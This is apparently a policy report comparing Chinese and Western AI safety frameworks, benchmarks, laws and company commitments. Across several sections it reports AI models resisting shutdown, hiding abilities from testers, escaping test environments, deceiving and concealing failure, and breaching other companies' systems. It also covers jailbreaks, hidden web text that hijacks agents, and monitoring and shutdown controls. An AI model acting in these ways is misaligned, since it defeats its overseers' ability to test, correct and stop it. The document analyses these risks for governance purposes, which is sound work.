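CAICT's benchmark originally tested content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. In February 2026, the think tank released a second version that added three areas, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The first, "frontier safety", covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The second covers particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport, and the third covers the safety of agents and the platforms they run on.

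CAICT has published much less than it says it can measure. During 2025, its published results covered only hallucination and the security of coding models, a narrower range than it had originally planned. In its first results of 2026, agents running on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. This suggests that a model can do well on content tests and still be dangerous once it has tools. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would evaluate the rest. CAICT also doesn't name the models it tested, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer product.

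The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, also under MIIT, is developing the other benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tests will subject models to unusual inputs and heavy workloads, while people check the process. The aim is to control hallucinations and data leaks, and to resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

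The July benchmark is supposed to cover 31 risks in five categories. The content standard has the same numbers, so the centre probably took its list from there. None of the six dimensions covers weapons, deception or loss of control. A company could therefore score very well on this benchmark without learning whether its model would accept being shut down, which CAICT's frontier tests are at least meant to examine.

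### Models that escape control

In 2024, TC260 described loss of control as a possibility for future AI. By 2026, it could point to industry reports of existing models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass its safeguards and refuse its user's instructions. It says such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluation and people's ability to control and interrupt the system.

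TC260 puts these warnings under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations", in the same group of inherent risks as hallucination. A model that resists shutdown thus counts as a defective product. This is sensible, because a developer can try to correct the behaviour without first deciding whether the model has anything like a will of its own. TC260 still classes the more dramatic possibility, that AI as a whole escapes human control, as a derivative risk.

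TC260 took the evidence in version 3.0 from industry reports and outside research instead of running its own experiments. But Chinese models have shown similar behaviour, so TC260 can't treat loss of control as a purely American problem. Agents based on Chinese models have learned to deceive, get round restrictions and conceal failure, according to research documents and experts cited in The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

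The preface to version 3.0 discusses a longer-term danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which can then improve its successors even faster. TC260 says signs of this acceleration have already appeared. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control, and it calls for attention and vigilance but doesn't say how much self-improvement would be too much.

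Preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles in 2025. The 2026 text of the principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The second version had also suggested that people keep the final decision at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to stop a system in an extreme situation.

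An obvious weakness of these measures is that a one-click stop is useful only if the model can't disable it. A developer would at least have to put the switch out of the model's reach and test it against a model that resists shutdown.

### Statements by leaders and plans for emergencies

Senior leaders have used language close to the framework's. In July 2026, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that the authorities should watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), one of China's top seven officials had already warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained AI competition.

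Other officials have worried about attacks from abroad. On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen was concerned about misuse by an adversary rather than misalignment, though *anquan* covers both.

Beijing can be concerned about control without wanting to slow AI down. The Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker thought that Chinese leaders had put AI safety up for discussion but had not yet settled on a position. Xi's speech in July made human control a more prominent theme, but a sentence about control doesn't specify what a developer should do when a model fails a test.

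Regulators have issued more practical instructions. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on agents. Under these guidelines, as summarised by The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, including "operational loss of control", and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

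Officials presented version 3.0 in similarly practical terms. In an interview published as CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that testing should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does. Companies would assess themselves, outside firms would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, listed polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails among the gaps in current testing. The first two are faults in the materials developers use to build a system. Wang did not mention models that resist their operators.

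Chinese authorities issued a series of warnings in early 2026 as an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in the country. According to Concordia AI, MIIT first warned of security flaws in some versions through its vulnerability database. The national cybersecurity emergency team then warned of malicious plug-ins, misunderstood instructions and hidden text on web pages that could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security also warned, in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The head of the National Data Administration said that a good agent should communicate risk honestly and provide solutions reliably.

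Chinese agencies therefore saw several different *anquan* problems in one product within a few weeks. The emergency mostly concerned security and reliability, and to a lesser extent content. It is some evidence that the state can react quickly to a faulty agent, but little evidence of how the state would handle one actively avoiding its operators.

### Whether "control" means social control

Because Chinese law forbids so much political speech, readers might suspect that officials who promise to keep AI under human control mean only that it must not weaken the Party's control over society.

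Some of the evidence supports this. The internet regulator, which enforces the content rules, also guides the framework. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". In the 2024 version, TC260 worried that AI's effects on employment, fertility and education would challenge the traditional social order. The current version still groups AI's escape from human control with disruption of social structures and culture.

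TC260 also uses "control" in more than one sense. In the 2025 version, "loss of control" also refers to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger comes from the people who obtain it. In version 3.0, TC260 describes the result of a successful prompt attack as unlawful output, a category that in China includes political speech.

The passages on models that escape control are much harder to read this way. They deal with shutdown scripts, test environments and system permissions, which have no political content. Of the 17 inherent risks in version 3.0, only the entries on prompt attacks and unsuitable training data mention unlawful output. According to The Straits Times, the regulator's website also carried an expert explanation that the 2025 principle is meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose".

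The authorities also have no need to disguise a demand for political censorship as a warning about models that cheat on tests. They openly require companies to suppress political content, and they publish the pass marks.

The May 2026 guidelines give users the final say over their agents. In version 3.0, TC260 also complains that users can't adjust the safety mechanisms of closed models and that outsiders can't easily audit them. This complaint is partly self-interested, because most of the leading closed models are American, while Chinese developers are known for open weights. Still, the rule and the complaint both favor giving users more control over AI, which suggests that social control isn't the only aim.

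An agent can be under one of the two kinds of control but not the other. Suppose an activist in China tells an agent to organise a protest, and the agent follows every instruction and stops when the activist presses the button. The agent is under human control in the technical sense, so it does not violate the principle on loss of control. The state would instead object under its content rules.

The social-control reading is therefore probably wrong about what the word means in these passages, though it may be partly right about why the Party cares. Even a government that cared only about its own power would have a motive to prevent an AI that nobody could shut down, because it couldn't control that AI either. The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans should have control. The guidelines name the user, but in a national emergency the Chinese state would presumably want to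 give the orders itself.

The framework also serves China's diplomacy, which could be a reason to doubt its sincerity. All three versions have an official English text, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements, records the foreign ministry's call in 2025 for a widely recognised safety governance framework. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi's visit to the White House, where AI was discussed, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but the summit doesn't explain the date, because TC260 has published every version during China's annual cybersecurity week in September. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 version was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because Chinese standards bodies had turned the first version into technical standards.

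### Guidance and binding law

The framework has never been compulsory. Liza Mark, a lawyer who advises companies on China, called the first version non-binding but helpful guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024). Wen said the same of version 3.0 in the China Daily interview, but added that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products. A company might therefore follow it to stay on good terms with regulators, even though the text carries no penalty.

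A public chatbot can fail the assessment it needs for filing if it gives too many answers that the content rules forbid. The assessment doesn't check whether a chatbot hides its abilities from testers, so one that does can still pass. Sheehan and Singer found that control of political content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns.

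Sheehan and Singer expect guidance to become stricter much faster in China than in the United States. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by that October. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

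TC260 set up a working group for AI safety in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has written a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI. Zhou told the group's first meeting that it should anticipate frontier risks. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more modest. They included agents, guardrails, risk grading, personal data and services with human-like personalities, but not weapons or loss of control by name. A standard on agents could still address some loss-of-control risks.

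As of late 2026, China does not seem to have a binding rule requiring developers to test models for catastrophic misuse or loss of control before release. The AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI. The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closest because they deal directly with loss of control, but they are not binding, and they concern how agents behave in use.

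A general AI law could fill the gap. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed that developers monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on, and take technical measures to prevent catastrophes. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law has called for technical safety standards, early warnings and accountability for extreme risks. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The scholars' drafts have no legal force, and it is unclear whether China will pass such a law or whether a final text would keep their provisions on extreme risks.

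## Safety as preventing catastrophic misuse and misalignment at Western developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks deal mainly with weapons and loss of control, which China's official frameworks address mostly through guidance. The companies wrote their policies voluntarily, starting with Anthropic in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the European Union.

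### From a severe harm to a release decision

The details differ between companies, but the method has five steps:

1. The company names a severe harm, such as an epidemic that terrorists start deliberately.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely.
3. It tests its models for that capability.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse, theft of the model or the model's own behaviour.
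5. Senior managers decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or, in extreme cases, to continue developing it.

The threshold applies to what a model can do, even if it normally refuses to do it. A model that refuses every question about pathogens could still cross the threshold, because someone might bypass the refusals or steal the weights. By contrast, a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent can pass China's content standard if it refuses to do so.

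OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible path from a model's capability to the harm, and to measure that capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to repair.

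Three capabilities currently meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent, so it needs safeguards during development.

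### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help "novices", people with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. A model that only repeats what a novice could have found online in 2021 doesn't reach the threshold, but one that can explain why the novice's laboratory work keeps failing might.

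To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI uses questions written by specialists on five stages of the process, from the initial idea to release. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most powerful settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. It still treats the score as a lower limit on the model's abilities, since someone may later discover a better way to use the model.

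OpenAI first runs automated tests, with a preset score that suggests the model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then reviews the results and can accept them or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert red-teamers. It considers all the evidence, not only the score.

A model at the High threshold needs security controls against theft and safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use to catch people who get help anyway, and limit the most sensitive abilities to users it trusts. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether these measures are enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee, and no outsider can veto the decision.

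OpenAI's Critical threshold covers any model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI says it will halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, also has two thresholds for these weapons. The lower one concerns significant help for people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A well-funded team would normally have to recruit a world-leading specialist to develop one, and there may be only a few hundred such specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could take that specialist's place.

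Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's replies for dangerous material. The company pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks that get past them. It has also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, and compared its results with those of the company's bounty programmes from April to September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system met its goal of at least matching all the participants combined, nearly three months ahead of schedule. This is good evidence that Anthropic tests the safeguard hard, but undiscovered jailbreaks may remain. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

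### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same general method and calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition of "tracked" levels and a higher security standard, but criticised the framework's continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

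| Framework | Hazards with thresholds | Meaning of severe harm | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | A threshold of its own, based on a system's access and its ability to commit sabotage |
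| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No separate threshold, but safeguards against misaligned models and research on deception of testers |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research | Severe risks from a model's high-impact capabilities | Part of the same risk area as AI research |

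Even these companies don't all set thresholds for the same risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have separate thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

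All three include the automation of AI research, because new capabilities could arrive faster than people can test and control them. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly causes progress to double in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

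OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher on this measure. It requires a generation of model improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace to last several months. If both companies used the same baseline, a threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI would also count a superhuman AI research scientist as Critical, even if progress had not yet accelerated.

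On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, but applying a numerical threshold can still require a lot of judgement.

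### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies have kept some freedom to proceed past their own thresholds, which weakens the thresholds as safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not have adequate protections ready in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

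Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It says it may pause in other cases but does not promise to.

OpenAI has a similar exception. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must then say so publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. The exception applies to developers in any country, so a Chinese release could trigger it.

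These exceptions make the promises less reliable for the public but possibly more honest, since a company might well abandon an unconditional promise as soon as a rival pulled ahead.

### Misalignment inside the laboratory

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to act independently and deceptively. Anthropic worries that such a system could secretly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It thinks this is most plausible, for now, inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or falsify evidence about their safety.

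China's filing rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public, whereas Anthropic's policy covers some models that no customer has used. OpenAI likewise requires safeguards against misalignment before it makes large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities.

OpenAI lists several arguments a developer could make for such a model. The developer could show that the model cannot carry out a harmful task alone, that it lacks the permissions to do so, or that human and AI overseers would reliably stop it. The developer could also show that the model follows instructions, even vague ones, or that it applies human values in new situations. OpenAI calls this last property "value alignment", a term TC260 also uses. But OpenAI counts few signs of deception or scheming as evidence of value alignment, whereas TC260's use of the term partly concerns unlawful output.

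OpenAI also studies models that perform differently in safety tests than in real conditions, a problem TC260 mentions too. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it will either find a way around it or conservatively assume that the model is more capable than it appears.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case for safety includes the claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Anthropic thus accepts that its models are imperfectly aligned. It also acknowledges that they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

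According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and later raised its estimate of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

An unreleased OpenAI model also breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company paused some research immediately and later stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks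 on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence than a staged test in a simulated office because the model affected another company's real systems. It shows that a developer can fail to contain a model even before release. It does not show that the model had a lasting aim of its own, because models sometimes learn to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, and a break-in could result from that kind of shortcut.

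OpenAI faced a second problem at the same time. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

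The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI should halt development at this point until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI allowed some of Astra's training and testing to continue under stricter security and paused much of the rest, then prepared stronger safeguards for release. The threshold therefore constrained OpenAI, but the company also decided for itself which controls were sufficient. It is now rewriting the framework because its models are reaching levels that were hypothetical when it first described them.

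### Errors, bias and politics

A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong drug dose, or describes one politician more kindly than another, would not normally reach a threshold in any of the three frameworks. Anthropic says it also considers risks that are not catastrophic important, but it leaves them to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with its models, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

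OpenAI moved persuasion from its safety framework to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The Model Spec prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. The company also bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates covert influence operations. Separate research covers bias and the effects of chatbots on users' emotional well-being.

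If a safety framework omits a subject, that is therefore poor evidence that the company ignores it. The omission does affect which problems can stop a release. Under the framework, a dangerous result in biology can stop one, but bias is not a reason to hold a model back.

China's content standard reverses these priorities, since a chatbot can fail it over discrimination or politics, but it includes no separate test of how much the chatbot could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's rule on political content covers people using its products to influence others, whereas the Chinese standard also protects the state from criticism.

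### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Other Western developers have adopted parts of this approach. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of 12 company policies, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that eight included conditions for halting development. The eight included the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI's.

Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not misalignment. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so the availability of other models and tools matters. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped inform its own criteria.

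xAI did include loss of control in its policy of August 2025. One of its criteria for release was that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. This has the advantage of being a clear number, but a model could pass while lying in nearly half of the test cases.

The French company Mistral promised a safety framework under the 2024 Seoul commitments but does not appear in METR's comparison. So "Western" is only a rough label for the catastrophe-centred meaning of safety, which is most fully developed at three companies.

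### California and the European Union

Governments have since written much of this meaning into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

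- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second and third items bring misalignment into the law, although a model could also carry out an unsupervised attack on a criminal's instructions. SB 53 sets a much lower numerical threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 100 people could be catastrophic under the law but would fall far short of the thousands that the framework requires. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and European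 rules.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own capability thresholds. It mainly turns a voluntary policy into a public promise that the state can enforce. A company with vague thresholds may therefore find it easier to comply than one with precise ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so. It names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety and security chapter must assess:

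1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear
2. Loss of control
3. Cyber offence
4. Harmful manipulation

The first three risks closely resemble the companies' own concerns. The fourth is a hazard that OpenAI had removed from its framework three months earlier, but OpenAI still signed the Code. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so safety has a broader meaning in Europe than in the company frameworks. Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

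### The neglect of present harm

Some researchers think this approach directs attention to the wrong problems. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracted from harms AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power.

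The companies can reply that they work on both catastrophic and lesser harms. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Another reason to give catastrophes a separate process is that a company cannot reverse a pandemic, whereas it can correct a model that gives a biased answer and perhaps compensate the people affected.

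There is some evidence against the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about different effects of AI. Headlines about existential danger made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and a company with a limited budget and number of safety researchers may still have to choose which risks to work on.

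The critics have a stronger case against the criteria themselves. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly. If a widely used model gave slightly worse advice to members of one ethnic group, no single answer would look like a disaster, but the total harm could be very large. The case for preventing a pandemic gives no reason to think this harm matters less. A developer could keep its catastrophe thresholds and also set a level of measured discrimination at which it would delay a release, just as it already sets one for help with weapons.

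## China's 2024 AI Safety Commitments compared with the Seoul commitments

Two sets of voluntary promises from 2024 can be compared almost clause by clause to show what companies in China and elsewhere meant by safety. In May, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul. On 24 December, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). Both groups promised to red-team their models, put people in charge of safety and tell the public about risks. Only the Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model if they could not make its risks tolerable.

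### Who signed

The Chinese companies appear under their legal names in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), a copy of the pledge's English text in an archive of AI laws and policies. Some of these names are hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, for example, and "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax. In familiar English names, the 17 are:

- Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary)
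- the younger model developers 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI
- the more specialised companies 360, 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime

Moonshot AI was the most notable company missing from the original signatories. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, named Moonshot and DeepSeek as developers of reasoning models that could compete with OpenAI's o1. By January 2026, the number of signatories had risen to 22, according to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CAICT's report does not name the new signatories, so Moonshot may be among them.

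The 16 companies on the first Seoul list included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, according to the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The British government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that day that the new organisations were MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the Californian AI developer Magic.

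Three Chinese companies have joined the Seoul commitments: Zhipu in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI in February 2025. All three also signed the Chinese pledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not joined the Seoul commitments by November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations does not fully explain the small number.

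### The clauses side by side

| Subject | Chinese pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible staff | A designated leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
| Risk management | "Safety risk baselines" and mitigation throughout development and deployment | Risk assessment throughout the life cycle, with thresholds for intolerable risk |
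| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update, with priority for safety and reliability in fields such as healthcare and law | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Protection from attack or theft | Training data, user data, trade secrets, software and hardware | Proprietary and unreleased model weights |
| Transparency | Capabilities, fields of use, limitations, risks and safety measures | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and how the company keeps its commitments |
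| Research | Risks of agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements" | Societal risks of frontier AI |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific clause |
| Labelling | No clause | Ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images |
| Risks the company can't reduce enough | No duty to halt | No development or deployment |

The transparency clauses match most closely. The Chinese clause on staff is, if anything, more concrete than its Seoul counterpart, because each company must designate a leader responsible for AI safety. However, the Seoul signatories must explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their models. The Chinese companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" in their preamble but don't promise a procedure for it.

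In their security clause, the Seoul signatories promise to prevent the theft of unreleased model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. The Chinese companies promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt the data they handle in operation, and stop their models from leaking users' files. Several of them publish their weights, so theft would matter less to them after release. Their clause on open-source projects addresses a danger that the Seoul text largely omits, although the word "appropriate" lets each company decide which precautions to take.

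The lack of a labelling clause in the Chinese commitments probably means little. Chinese regulators were already preparing compulsory labelling rules, so a voluntary promise would have added hardly anything.

The different meanings of safety matter most in testing. Seoul signatories look for severe and novel threats, while the Chinese companies promise to concentrate on how well a large model understands, reasons and makes decisions, and how it performs in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. There are good reasons for this emphasis. In CAICT's tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle other media, such as images, did so in more than 30%. CAICT warns that wrong advice from a medical model could directly endanger a patient's life.

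The same test result can suggest greater safety under one text and greater danger under the other. Suppose a new model correctly answers 95% of a set of hard questions about viruses, up from 60% for its predecessor. This is an improvement in reliability for a hospital, and it counts as one under the Chinese testing clause. A Seoul signatory would also have to ask whether the model was approaching a dangerous threshold, because more accurate answers about viruses are also more useful to an attacker.

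### Thresholds and baselines

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full Seoul procedure for severe risks. A company first sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without precautions. It explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then checks how close its models are to the thresholds and describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below them. It may continue development or release only if it judges the remaining risk low enough, and "in the extreme" it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

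The nearest Chinese equivalent is the promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". In an expanded version of the pledge from July 2025, the Chinese wording is 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线, literally "proactively set *anquan* risk baselines that meet actual needs". The English of this clause hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the Chinese probably didn't either. "Realistic" is a loose translation of "that meet actual needs", which suggests that each company can fit the baselines to its own business.

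The word for "baseline", 基线, leaves unclear whether a company must ever stop. In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum set of protections. CAICT uses the word in much the same way when it advises developers to establish a safety baseline at the design stage, with common standards for the models they accept. But the same report also uses "safety baseline" to describe OpenAI's framework, under which only models of medium risk or lower could be deployed. (That rule comes from the framework's first version, though CAICT attributes it to the second.) A Chinese signatory could therefore set a baseline that works exactly like a Seoul threshold, or it could list routine precautions and still say that it had kept its promise.

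Suppose red-teamers find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the developer has no safeguard that reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory with a threshold for biological weapons would break its promise if it released the model. A company that had signed only the Chinese pledge would need a process for reducing the risk, and would have to inform the public about it. The company could then release the model unless its own baseline ruled that out.

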